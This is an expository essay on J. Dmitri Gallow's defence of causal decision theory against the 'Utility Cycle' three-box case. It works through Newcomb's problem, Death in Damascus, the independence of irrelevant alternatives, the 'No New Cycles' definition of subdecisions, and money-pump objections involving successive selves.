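# J. Dmitri Gallow's "Escaping the Cycle": causal decision theory and cyclic preferences

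## Causal decision theory and advice that changes as you decide

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2022) defends causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose whatever you expect to bring about the best results. Gallow describes a choice among three boxes, called Utility Cycle, in which followers of CDT seem to break two very plausible principles of consistent choice and can end up paying money for nothing. Gallow argues that they keep both principles once they have a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one, and that the lost money comes from a conflict between a person's earlier and later selves.

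### Utility, and what your choice tells you

An option is something you can choose. A state is a way the world may be that your choice cannot influence, such as what somebody put in a box yesterday. You don't know which state is the real one, but you have a probability P(K) for each state K, and choosing option X in state K has some value for you, V(X, K). The utility of X is the average of those values, weighted by the probabilities:

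U(X) = Σ P(K) · V(X, K), summing over the states K.

Orthodox CDT is the theory that you should choose an option with the highest U by your current probabilities.

Your choice cannot change the state, but it can be evidence about it. If a good predictor filled the box after guessing what you would do, then learning what you chose tells you something about the contents. So we also need the utility that X would have once you had learned only that you chose Y:

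U_Y(X) = Σ P(K | Y) · V(X, K).

Here Y may be the same option as X. Brian Skyrms, in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), uses this quantity to define a *ratifiable* act as one that has the highest utility on the supposition that you choose it. U(X) is the average of U_Y(X) over all your options Y, weighted by your option probabilities, meaning your probabilities for choosing each of them. Your opinion about what you will do can therefore affect the calculation of what you ought to do.

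Evidential decision theory (EDT), the main rival of CDT, ranks each option X by U_X(X). You should choose the option you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen. The two theories part company over Newcomb's problem, which Gallow sets up with two boxes, L (for "less") and M (for "more"). You may take one. If the producers of a game show predicted that you would take L, they put $100 in L and $110 in M. If they predicted M, they left L empty and put $10 in M. Their predictions are 90% reliable, and dollars measure value. Then

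U_L(L) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

U_M(M) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20

and evidentialists take L. But M holds $10 more than L in both states, so U(M) is $10 higher than U(L) whatever you think the producers did. Causalists take M.

Gallow sides with the causalists here and supports the verdict with a story. Suppose an evidentialist is playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, and cares only about his welfare. Oliver has looked into the boxes and begs for M, as he would whatever he saw. The evidentialist refuses, and also refuses to let him describe the contents, because the description would lead the evidentialist to take M, currently valued at 20. If the producers threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless he may speak, the evidentialist lets them take it, since 90 − 60 is still more than 20. The evidentialist therefore lets Oliver lose $60 to avoid learning what would be best for him.

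### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, M stays ahead however confident you are of taking either box. Other cases are harder for causalists. The best known comes from a story Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978, about a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and learns there that Death had expected to find him in Aleppo. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) gives an asymmetric version. Death has predicted which of the two cities you will go to and is waiting in the predicted city. If you go to Damascus, the probability that Death is there is 90%. If you go to Aleppo, it is only 60%. Living is worth 10 and dying 0.

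Going to Aleppo is worth 4 if you have learned that you chose Aleppo (a 40% chance of living) and 9 if you have learned that you chose Damascus. Going to Damascus is worth 6 on the first supposition and 1 on the second. Let a be your probability of going to Aleppo. Averaging gives

U(Aleppo) = 4a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 6a + 1(1 − a) = 5a + 1

| a | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
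| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 4/5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |

According to causal decision theory, you should go to Aleppo if a, your probability of going there, is below 4/5, and to Damascus if it is above 4/5. If you start at a = 1/2, Aleppo is much better, so you resolve to go there. You are then nearly sure that you will go to Aleppo, so Death is probably there and Damascus is the better choice. If you then resolve to go to Damascus, Aleppo becomes the better choice again.

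Gallow calls a two-option decision *self-undermining* when each option, once chosen, has lower utility than the other, and *self-reinforcing* when each, once chosen, has higher utility. Gallow's example of a self-reinforcing decision replaces Death with a fairy godmother who leaves cake in the city she predicts, with the same reliabilities. This swaps the two utility formulas, so U(Aleppo) = 5a + 1 and U(Damascus) = 9 − 5a. Orthodox CDT requires someone who starts out more than 80% confident of going to Aleppo to go there. If they decide on Damascus anyway, their decision lowers a, and CDT then requires Damascus.

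One might defend this by treating the starting probability as evidence of what the godmother predicted. Gallow accepts that it sometimes is, but not always. You may be unable to tell by introspection what your own probabilities are. Or you may be an evidentialist, who will go to Damascus whatever the starting probability was, so it carries no information about the cake.

Gallow finds it most disturbing that you can see the reversal coming in Death in Damascus. Before choosing Aleppo, you already know that choosing it would be evidence that Death is there. Under orthodox CDT, this doesn't affect how you rank the options, but it gives you a reason to reconsider once you have decided. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should take account of all the relevant information it can before reaching a verdict. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow adds that a permission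 isn't real if it lapses whenever you use it.

A causalist might reply that what you know in advance is only conditional (*if* I choose Aleppo, Death is probably there), and that evidentialists end up with box L by letting such conditional facts guide their choice. The reply has some force, because it shows that Gallow needs a way to use some of the foreseeable information and not the rest. The theory Gallow proposed in 2020 is meant to provide one.

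### Deliberating to equilibrium

Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have another remedy, which stays closer to orthodox CDT. On their view, when you find that Aleppo has the higher utility, you should become somewhat more confident that you will go there, rather than certain, and then calculate again. Starting from a = 1/2, you might move to 0.7, where Aleppo's lead has shrunk to 5.5 against 4.5. If you overshoot to 0.9, Damascus leads by the same margin, so you lower your confidence in Aleppo. At a = 4/5 both cities are worth 5, and you have no reason to change your confidence. This is an equilibrium, because all the options to which you give some probability have equal utility and no option that you have ruled out has more. In this case the only equilibrium is 4/5 for Aleppo and 1/5 for Damascus.

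Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), reaches the view from a maxim named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. His example is Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 90% chance given that he presses. Pressing therefore has a utility of 8.9 at first and −89 once Johnny is sure he will press (Arntzenius prints −80). If he decides not to press, he will wish he were pressing. He avoids regret only by ending his deliberation undecided, with a probability of about one in ten that he will press. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that some equilibrium always exists, provided that there are finitely many options and states and that the rule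 for updating your probabilities is continuous.

In Death in Damascus it doesn't matter which of the three theories you follow, because there is only one equilibrium. The cake case has three equilibria, which are certainty of Aleppo (worth 6), certainty of Damascus (worth 9), and the 4/5–1/5 mixture (worth 5). Arntzenius requires an equilibrium that no other exceeds in utility, so everyone should go to Damascus. For Skyrms and Joyce, the answer depends on where you start. Someone who begins at a = 0.9 will find that Aleppo has the higher utility, grow more confident of it, and end up with the equilibrium worth 6 instead of the one worth 9. By Gallow's definition, Arntzenius's theory is therefore stable, since its verdicts don't depend on your option probabilities, while Skyrms's and Joyce's theories are not.

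It is less clear what a person in the 4/5–1/5 state should do. Arntzenius tentatively holds that a "mixed decision" is just the set of probabilities you give your own acts at the end of deliberation, so decision theory evaluates those probabilities and never the acts. He admits that this is odd. Benjamin Plommer, in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), argues that in many of the relevant cases the proposal relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utility, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's version. Saira Khan, in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), describes Skyrms's agent as remaining undecided, whereas Joyce's agent may choose the mixture itself if a suitable chance device is available. Without one, Joyce says you "pick", meaning that rational deliberation has ended in a tie and some process that isn't sensitive to utilities breaks it.

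Gallow's review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the volume that contains Joyce's 2018 essay, raises a difficulty for picking. You must drink one of two vials, and a predictor who is right 60% of the time has put poison in the one she expects you to take. For a tiny fee you can let a coin decide, and she can't predict the coin. Joyce's advice is to save the fee, deliberate until you are evenly balanced between left and right, and pick. But picking has a 60% chance of killing you, while the coin has only a 50% chance. If you instead had to choose between the coin and letting your later self pick, Joyce would have you pay for the coin. Gallow cannot see why it should matter whether you pick now or later, since either way you pick after rational deliberation has ended. That seems right to the extent that something other than deliberation really does settle the pick. Joyce can still insist that picking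 is not itself an option in the first case, where the only options are left, right and the coin.

Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same problem in the blog post *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021). Suppose that Death can foresee how your indecision will resolve itself. Then being evenly undecided between Aleppo and Damascus means certain death, although for all you know a straight decision for either city would have given you a 50% chance of living. So indecision is not stable, and neither city is ratifiable. Schwarz sharpens the case by making Death infallible about people who dither and only 60% reliable about people who decide outright. If you just pick a city and take the 40% chance of living, you are choosing an option that you will expect to be worse than the other.

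Gallow replied in the comments that Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium even if you list indecision as a third option. That equilibrium gives indecision probability zero and splits the probability evenly between the cities, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Gallow concluded that deliberational causalists should not count indecision as an option. Schwarz agreed, but held that indecision can still be the *solution* to a decision problem, and that its bad consequences then have to count. Schwarz's position seems stronger, since excluding indecision from the options does not make it safer.

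Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) avoids the problem by not requiring equilibrium. On Armendt's "unadorned" CDT, the rational act at any moment is the one with the highest utility given your beliefs at that moment. A change in the advice is an update based on new information, not a retraction. You may deliberate until you reach equilibrium, but deliberation takes time, and if you stop early you should do what your current beliefs favour. Armendt also suggests a shortcut, which is that once you see that you are in a case like Death in Damascus, you can just pick an act. Schwarz had complained that nobody defends "orthodox CDT", which Schwarz took to be the rule that you go by the probabilities you had before deliberating. Gallow answered that the orthodox theory concerns your utilities at whatever time we ask about, and named Armendt as a defender.

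Calling the change in advice an update only partly answers Gallow's complaint. An adviser can reasonably change her advice when news comes in, but this is harder to excuse if she knew exactly what news would follow if you took her advice. Armendt fairly replies that disliking instability gives you no reason to prefer one particular option. Choosing either city gives you bad news about that city, and you need a further principle to say which news is worse.

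### What all causalists share

Gallow thinks cases like these are a reason to doubt orthodox CDT, but the argument of the 2022 paper does without them. It needs only a weaker claim:

According to *Minimal CDT*, if you must choose between X and Y, and X's utility would exceed Y's whichever you chose, so that U_X(X) > U_X(Y) and U_Y(X) > U_Y(Y), then X is required and Y is impermissible.

Orthodox causalists must accept Minimal CDT, because U(X) and U(Y) are averages over the two suppositions with the same weights. If X is ahead on both suppositions, it is ahead whatever probabilities you give to the options. Deliberational causalists accept it too, because the only equilibrium in such a case is certainty that you will choose X. According to Gallow, a number of heterodox causalists also accept it, including Ralph Wedgwood, David Barnett, Jack Spencer, Abelard Podgorski and Gallow himself. In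 Newcomb's problem, Minimal CDT requires M, which is ahead by 100 to 90 supposing you take L and by 20 to 10 supposing you take M.

It gives no verdict in Death in Damascus. Aleppo has a higher utility than Damascus (9 to 1) if you choose Damascus, but a lower one (4 to 6) if you choose Aleppo, so neither city meets the condition. The same is true of every self-undermining or self-reinforcing decision. In Utility Cycle, the utilities shift with your option probabilities when all three boxes are on offer. But Gallow's argument uses choices between two boxes at a time, and in each of those, one box has the higher utility whichever you take. Neither Armendt's updating nor deliberation to equilibrium changes the verdicts in these two-box choices.

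## Three boxes, a cycle of preferences and Gallow's answer

You may take one of three boxes, A, B and C, and you get whatever is inside. A predictor filled them yesterday after guessing which one you would take. Whichever box you take, there is an 80% chance that she expected it and a 10% chance for each of the others. The contents depend only on her guess:

| | She expected A | She expected B | She expected C |
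|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Box B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Box C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

A negative number is a bill that you have to pay. Gallow calls this decision Utility Cycle.

Suppose you have learned only that you chose A. Then

U_A(A) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 = 0

U_A(B) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 70

U_A(C) = 0.8 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = −70

The other boxes work the same way. If you take B, C looks better by 70, and if you take C, A does. Let a, b and c be your probabilities for taking each box. Averaging over them gives

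U(A) = 70c − 70b

U(B) = 70a − 70c

U(C) = 70b − 70a

Someone with a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2 gives boxes A, B and C utilities of −7, 21 and −14, and so favours B. Once they are sure of taking B, they favour C. Once they are sure of taking C, they favour A, and then B again. The only equilibrium is a probability of one third for each box.

Now take C off the menu. You can't choose it, so c = 0 and b = 1 − a, but there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected you to. The utilities become

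U(A) = 70a − 70

U(B) = 70a

so B is ahead by 70 whatever you expect to do. You can also see this from the table. B is $100 better than A if the predictor expected A or B, and $200 worse if she expected C. With C off the menu, the chance that she expected C is 10% whichever box you take, and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. In the same way, C beats B by 70 when A is missing, and A beats C by 70 when B is missing. Minimal CDT therefore requires B over A, C over B, and A over C.

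Evidentialists have no such cycle. U_A(A), U_B(B) and U_C(C) are all 0, so they are indifferent between any two boxes and between all three.

Similar cases appeared before Gallow's. Arif Ahmed used one to defend CDT in *Push the Button* (2012). Many people think CDT gives the wrong advice when the act that probably causes the best outcome is also evidence that it will cause the worst, as with Johnny's button for killing psychopaths. Ahmed argued that anyone who trusts this intuition must accept intransitive preferences in another case, and that this is untenable. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden discussed a similar case in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015), which examines theories on which what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do. In Utility Cycle, the cycle comes from a claim that causalists share. But orthodox causalists don't have cyclic preferences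 at any one moment, because each box then has a definite utility, and a ranking by numbers can't be cyclic. The cycle appears only across their choices from different menus.

### Two principles of consistent choice

In a story that people attribute to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a man who has to choose between steak and chicken asks for the steak. The waiter mentions that there is also fish. "Oh, in that case," the man says, "I'll have the chicken." His behaviour seems irrational, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) explains why:

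*IIA*: if X is impermissible in a decision between X and Y, then X is impermissible in a decision between X, Y and Z.

(Abelard Podgorski uses the same name for a different principle, that your preference between X and Y should depend only on U_X(X), U_X(Y), U_Y(X) and U_Y(Y). Neither principle implies the other.)

Suppose you may take A when all three boxes are on offer. By Minimal CDT, you may not take A when the choice is between A and B. So adding C has made an impermissible option permissible, which IIA rules out. The same conflict arises if you may take B from all three, since you may not take B over C, or if you may take C, since you may not take C over A. The argument assumes that you may take at least one of the three boxes. If you may take none of them, adding a box has not made any option permissible, so there is no conflict with IIA.

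The second principle concerns choices that you make in stages. Decision theorists call a choice from the whole menu at once the "normal form" and a choice in stages the "extensive form", and so Gallow calls the principle normal-form extensive-form equivalence (NEE), although it runs in only one direction:

*NEE* applies when you are certain that you will stay rational, keep your desires and learn nothing unexpected. Under this principle, if you may pass over X when choosing between X, Y and Z, you may also pass over X when you can either take it or go on to choose between Y and Z.

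If you may order steak from a menu of chicken, steak and fish, then you may turn down the fish when the waiter asks about it first. The provisos matter because you could have a good reason to take the fish now if you thought you would later choose badly or want something else.

Gallow applies NEE to two staged versions of Utility Cycle. In "A or not-A", you can take A at the first stage, or decline it and choose between B and C at the second. You know that you will follow Minimal CDT and so will take C if you decline A. Your first choice is therefore effectively between A and C, and you must take A. In "B or not-B", you can take B at the first stage, or decline it and choose between A and C at the second. You know that you would then take A, so your first choice is effectively between B and A, and you must take B.

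The conflict is easiest to see by applying NEE in reverse. You may not pass over A in the first staged decision or B in the second, so by NEE you may not pass over either box on the full menu. But you can take only one box. Here too, the argument assumes that some box is permissible.

### When one decision is part of another

Both derivations treat the choice between A and B as a smaller decision contained in the choice between A, B and C. Gallow calls this a subdecision, and argues that a choice from a smaller menu isn't always a subdecision of the choice from the larger one. Suppose your boss has invited you to dinner. If she offers soda or beer, you take soda, because you don't want to look like a drunkard. If she offers soda, beer or whiskey, you take beer, because soda would now look straight-laced and whiskey intemperate. This doesn't violate IIA in any objectionable way, because you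 care about what your boss infers from your drink, and adding whiskey to the menu changes that. Her offer of whiskey is also evidence about how she will react.

The Simple View, as Gallow calls it, is a natural way to separate this case from the steak and chicken. It counts the smaller decision as a subdecision if each of its options and states can be paired with its own counterpart in the larger decision and two conditions hold. You must value each option in each state exactly as you value their counterparts, and each state, given each option, must be as probable as its counterpart. The dinner doesn't meet the first condition because you no longer value drinking beer in the same way. But the choice between two boxes meets both. Whether or not you can take C, box A contains the same amount in each state, and if you take A, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected it. If the Simple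 View is right, causalists really do violate IIA.

They could escape by also requiring your probabilities of choosing each option to match across the two decisions. But in a choice between two options, these probabilities add up to 100%, so they could match those in a three-option choice only if you were certain that you wouldn't take the third option. Gallow objects that IIA would then be trivial, because anyone who leaves every option open would never face a decision that had another as a subdecision.

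A more promising idea is to require the unconditional probabilities of the states to match. This would suit orthodox causalists, because U ranks the old options the same way on both menus if the values and state probabilities are the same. IIA would still apply to ordinary decisions, where your choice is no evidence about the state. There is also a plausible reason why it wouldn't apply to Utility Cycle, since the probability that the predictor expected C is 0.1 + 0.7c on the full menu, instead of 0.1. B's lead over A is then 70 − 210c, which disappears once c reaches one third.

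Gallow rejects this as well, because your state probabilities change while you deliberate. As you become more confident that you will take B, you also become more confident that the predictor expected B. Every decision is a subdecision of itself. So if a subdecision must have the same state probabilities, the decision you face after deliberating is not the one you faced before, and you have escaped a decision just by thinking about it. Gallow finds this hard to make sense of, since facing a decision means being forced to choose one of the options. You would also have wasted your time deliberating about a decision that would be gone by the time you chose, when you could have thought about the one you would face at the end.

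This objection is weaker than it looks against an orthodox causalist such as Armendt, for whom the rational act at any moment depends on your beliefs at that moment. "The decision you face" can mean the situation you are in throughout your deliberation, until you take a box. It can also mean everything that bears on which box you may take now, and for Armendt that changes as you deliberate. Gallow himself describes a decision by its options, states, values and probabilities, and some of those probabilities change during deliberation. An orthodox causalist can therefore say that IIA compares decisions in the second sense, without saying that anyone escapes a choice by thinking. Gallow has a better reason to avoid the proposal. Someone who wants a theory whose verdicts don't depend on option probabilities shouldn't appeal to those probabilities to explain away a violation of IIA.

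### No New Cycles

Gallow's own proposal uses preferences between pairs of options. Your pairwise rational preference between two options in a larger decision is the preference it would be rational to have if the other options were removed, the states and values stayed the same, and you updated your probabilities on the supposition that you will choose one of the two. If Minimal CDT is right, these preferences form a cycle in Utility Cycle, with B preferred to A, C to B, and A to C.

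When only A and B are on offer, you have a reason to prefer B and no reason to prefer A. When you add C, you can also compare A and B indirectly, because A is better than C and C is better than B. Gallow thinks that this gives you a new reason to prefer A to B, and that C is therefore relevant to the choice between them. The resulting definition adds one condition to the Simple View.

*No New Cycles*: D is a subdecision of D\* if and only if you can pair the options and states of D with counterparts in D\* so that, for every option X and state K in D,

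- you value X in K exactly as you value their counterparts;
- K is as probable given X as its counterpart is given X's counterpart;
- X's counterpart is not in any cycle of pairwise rational preference with an option of D\* that has no counterpart in D.

Here a cycle is a series of options in which you either prefer each option to the next or are indifferent between the two, and the same holds for the last option and the first. At least one of these must be a preference.

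Gallow then restates the two principles. According to IIA′, if X is impermissible in D, and D is a subdecision of D\*, then X's counterpart is impermissible in D\*. The choice between A and B is not a subdecision of the choice among all three boxes, because C is a new option that forms a cycle with A and B. The same is true of the other two pairs. So IIA′ doesn't apply, and the first derivation fails.

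NEE′ keeps the old provisos and adds another, that the first-stage and second-stage decisions must both be subdecisions of the choice from the full menu. In "A or not-A", you know you will take C if you decline A, so declining A corresponds to taking C. That makes B the new option, and B forms a cycle with A and C. So NEE′ doesn't apply to this decision or, by the same reasoning, to "B or not-B".

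Calling B a new option here is a little odd, because when you face "A or not-A" you can get B by declining A and then taking B. B drops out of the first-stage choice only because you predict that you won't take it later. Gallow can say that you have no control now over what you will do at the second stage, so you can't choose B yet. But someone who thinks you can settle on a whole plan at the start will say that all three boxes are on both menus.

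It may also seem suspicious that C gives you a reason to prefer A to B. In the dinner case, the whiskey changes something about the beer, whereas box C doesn't change what is in the other two boxes or what taking them would tell you. Transitivity gives Gallow's idea some support, though. If you think that the preferences you form on a single menu should be transitive, you already think that preferring A to C and C to B counts in favour of preferring A to B. Utility Cycle is unusual because this consideration conflicts with the direct comparison of A and B. Orthodox causalists have less reason to accept the explanation, because for them the ranking of A and B depends on how likely they are to take C, not merely on whether they can. An orthodox causalist who gives C a probability of 1% still ranks B above A by about 68 on the full menu.

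The definition also exempts more decisions than necessary. Suppose there is a fourth box, E, that always contains a bill for $1,000. It is impermissible to take E when the only alternative is A. If we add B and C, they form a cycle with A, so the choice between A and E is not a subdecision of the choice between all four boxes, and IIA′ no longer implies that E is impermissible. The same problem arises if we start with B or C instead of A. But E isn't in the cycle, and adding B and C gives you no reason to take it. Gallow could easily fix this by suspending IIA only when the new cycle contains both the option that was impermissible and the option that beat it. His later proof that causalists can always satisfy the revised principles needs only cycles of that kind.

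### Rejecting IIA, or accepting a dilemma

Gallow names Ralph Wedgwood and David Barnett as causalists who reject IIA. Wedgwood's "benchmark theory" starts from the principle that you should judge an act in each state only against what the other available acts would achieve in that state. Adding an act can change that standard, which helps explain why IIA causes trouble for the theory. Robert Bassett argues in *A Critique of Benchmark Theory* (2015) that the theory's supporters must both endorse and reject IIA.

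It isn't obvious how much separates Gallow from people who reject IIA. Gallow thinks that you should be indifferent between the three boxes on the full menu, whatever your option probabilities are. So you may take A when B and C are both available, but not when only B is. Someone who rejects IIA can say the same. They disagree about whether this pattern breaks a good principle or falls outside it. No New Cycles doesn't remove the pattern, if that is what bothers you, but it does give you a reason to think that Morgenbesser's customer and the causalist are doing different things.

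William Harper instead said in 1986 that similar decisions are dilemmas, in which no option is permissible. That would let causalists keep Minimal CDT along with IIA and NEE as first stated, because both derivations assume that some box is permissible. The view follows naturally if a permissible option has to be ratifiable, since whichever box you take, you will expect another to be better by 70. But you still have to choose, and the view gives you no advice. If box E were available, the view would also imply that taking E is impermissible, but not that it is any worse than taking A.

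Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a more permissive variant, on which every option is permissible whenever none is ratifiable. In the original Utility Cycle, this sensibly lets you take any of the boxes, although it again violates IIA as first stated. But when E is added, none of the four boxes is ratifiable, so the variant also lets you take E, a bill for $1,000, when you could have had a box with an expected value of 0. Gallow's indifference between A, B and C seems better than either approach.

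### Whether IIA can still be a neutral test

People usually appeal to a principle like IIA hoping to judge theories of choice without first agreeing on one. No New Cycles makes this harder, because you can't tell whether one decision is a subdecision of another until you know which pairwise preferences are rational. Gallow doesn't discuss what this means for the dispute with evidentialists, but it is fairly easy to work out.

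Evidentialists rank each option X by U_X(X). If the values and conditional probabilities match, as the Simple View requires, this number is the same on every menu. Evidentialist preferences therefore never form cycles, and the extra condition in No New Cycles makes no difference to them. Unlike causalists, evidentialists will count the choice between A and B as a subdecision of Utility Cycle. An evidentialist who accuses causalists of violating IIA′ has to assume that causalists' pairwise preferences are wrong, which is the point in dispute.

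One could instead test each theory against its own pairwise preferences. Orthodox CDT fails this test in Gallow's example Fortunate Prediction. But the test is too lenient in other cases. Suppose a theory recommended steak over chicken, chicken over fish and fish over steak, for no reason at all. Because all three dishes would be in a cycle, IIA′, applied to the theory's own preferences, would forbid nothing when the third dish was added to the menu. We would want to say that those preferences aren't *really* rational, but then we would be relying on a view about rational preference that doesn't come from IIA.

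Expected utility theory has a familiar version of this problem. As Schwarz notes in a blog post, apparent violations go away if you describe the outcomes more finely, for instance by treating $1,000 from a risky gamble as a different outcome from a sure $1,000. But if you may draw any distinction you like, the theory no longer rules anything out. Gallow's proposal is much more restrictive, since the only new distinction it allows is whether an added option creates a cycle.

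Causalists and evidentialists still agree when your choice is no evidence about the state. U_Y(X) is then the same for every Y, and both sides rank the options in the same way, with no cycles. So they can agree that Morgenbesser's customer is irrational, assuming that he only cares about the food. They can also agree on some narrower principles. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow considers an option that is worse than every alternative in an especially strong sense: for each alternative, there is some number such that the bad option is always worth less than it and the alternative is always worth more. He proposes that removing such an option from the menu should never make a rational choice irrational. Applying this principle requires only the payoffs, not a theory of pairwise preference. It covers box E, which can never be in a cycle because every other box beats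 it. But it doesn't apply to the original three boxes, since each might contain $100, nothing or a bill.

An evidentialist could also stop arguing about subdecisions and defend IIA with the Simple View built in, as a principle in its own right. Causalists violate that principle in Utility Cycle. The restaurant story doesn't settle whether the principle is plausible there, because the customer's order is no evidence of the steak's quality. Evidentialists need some other reason to think that the causalist's choices among the boxes are irrational, and the most obvious one is that those choices can cost money.

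## Losing money through a series of rational choices

Suppose you send an assistant to fetch a box for you, and the predictor has guessed which box the assistant will end up taking. You ask for A. Before leaving, the assistant offers to fetch B instead if you pay $60. C is now off the menu, and your next answer is final. If a is your probability of ending up with A, then

U(stay with A) = 70a − 70

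U(switch to B) = 70a − 60

Switching is better by 10 whatever a is, so Minimal CDT requires you to pay. Yet a moment ago you could have asked for B and paid nothing.

You lose money even if you foresee the offer. Gallow supposes you know that the assistant will offer B if you ask for A, C if you ask for B, and A if you ask for C, always for $60. Each switch is worth the same amount to you, and more than $60, so you will pay to switch whichever box you ask for first. The box you end up with is as likely to hold a bill for $100 as to hold $100, so you lose $60 on average.

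You would also have been $60 better off, whatever the predictor expected, if you had asked for your final box at the start and then refused to switch. One sequence of choices *causally dominates* another if it would bring about a better result in every state. Here, Minimal CDT permits only causally dominated sequences.

### Paying for the order of the choices

Gallow's second example, Pay or A, has no assistant. At the first stage you either pay $60 or don't. If you pay, you then face "B or not-B", where Minimal CDT leads you to take B. If you don't pay, you face "A or not-A", where it leads you to take A. You know this in advance, so your first choice is between B for $60 and A for nothing. This is the same choice the assistant offered, and you pay.

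You would have done $60 better in every state by keeping your money, declining A at the second stage and choosing B over C at the third.

Evidentialists value each box at 0, so they value not paying at 0 and paying at −60. They never pay, and on average they break even. If they decline A and take B, they finish $60 ahead of the causalist whatever the predictor expected. But they are indifferent between the boxes, so they may take A instead, and then they are ahead only on average.

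### Why causalists can't blame the boxes

Causalists also make less money than evidentialists in Newcomb's problem, and they have a standard answer to "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), illustrates it with a case about eye colour. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes only the opaque box will usually end up richer than a green-eyed person who takes both. But the blue-eyed person passed up $1,000 and is rich because of the observer's judgement. Causalists say that evidentialists similarly do well in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gives them better boxes to choose from.

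This answer works if you consider the assistant's offer on its own. When people stay with A, the predictor has usually expected them to, so A is empty and B holds $100. When people switch to B, she has usually expected that, so B is empty and A holds a bill for $100. The switchers lose $60, but most of them would have lost $100 by staying.

It fails once we include the first choice. Whatever the predictor expected, one of the three boxes holds $100, one is empty and one holds a bill to pay, and you could have taken any of them for free. The causalist had the same opportunities as the evidentialist and then paid $60.

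### A conflict between successive selves

Gallow admits that No New Cycles does nothing about these losses. He points out that evidentialists lose money in other sequences of choices, but he relies more on a defence with three premises.

The first premise is that you can't bind your later selves. At the start of Pay or A, you might like to keep your money, decline A and take B, but you can't choose that sequence now. Your second-stage self would take A, and even if it didn't, your third-stage self would take C instead of B. The second premise is that we should judge a choice by the options the chooser has at the time. At the first stage, these are in effect A for nothing and B for $60. The third premise is that several agents can each choose rationally and still bring about a result that is bad for all of them. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by adding a cow to the shared pasture,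 and together they ruin it. If your successive selves are like separate agents, their joint loss doesn't show that any of them chose irrationally.

The defence comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004). In its main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking each piece is better for her whatever she does about the others, so if her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, she takes them all and loses the Garden. To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about her. Every adviser should say yes. According to the paper, such agents suffer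 "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

The loss is harder to excuse in Pay or A, because the case ends after three stages. Eve has no best number of pieces to take, since one more is always better, but someone facing Pay or A can take a box without paying for it.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) raises a further difficulty for Brian Hedden's defence of such losses, which compares them to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, as the herders do, whereas your successive selves want the same thing and know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. The example of Eve's advisers shows that a common aim isn't always enough. In Pay or A, your selves can't settle on a box because the preferences they share are cyclic. They agree about every pair of boxes, and even your first-stage self would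 take C if the choice were only between B and C.

Gustafsson says much the same of his own money pumps, which are series of offers that lead you to pay for what you could have kept for free. He grants that the first payment may be rational given your preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, whose cyclic structure prevents you from securing the free option. If he is right, the comparison with the commons shows at most that the payments are rational *if* the causalist's pairwise preferences are. Gallow has to defend those preferences with the case for Minimal CDT, such as the story of Oliver.

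### Binding yourself and keeping to plans

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalises the defence into the Binding Principle, according to which a theory's counterintuitive result doesn't count against it if the result arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Binding here means having an extra option, such as leaving irrevocable instructions. Willpower wouldn't help, because someone who always follows the theory will never carry out a plan that departs from it.

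Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, and his discussion shows that it would be awkward for causalists in particular. They often answer "why aren't you rich?" with cases in which evidentialists do worse. In one of Arntzenius's, you bet on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Evidentialists then always bet on the Red Sox, since it is better to win $2 than $1 and better to lose $1 than $2. They can expect to lose $7 overall, while causalists bet on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. But evidentialists who could bind themselves beforehand would bet on the Yankees too, so by the principle the case doesn't count against them. Binding doesn't help causalists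 in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before they were born. The principle would therefore rule out the causalists' examples but still let evidentialists use Newcomb's problem against them.

Meacham also compares the principle to an older one, which excuses a theory's bad results if they arise only for agents who can't randomise, and thinks both fail for similar reasons. Schwarz accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and he has some sympathy for the view that they must also be able to bind themselves.

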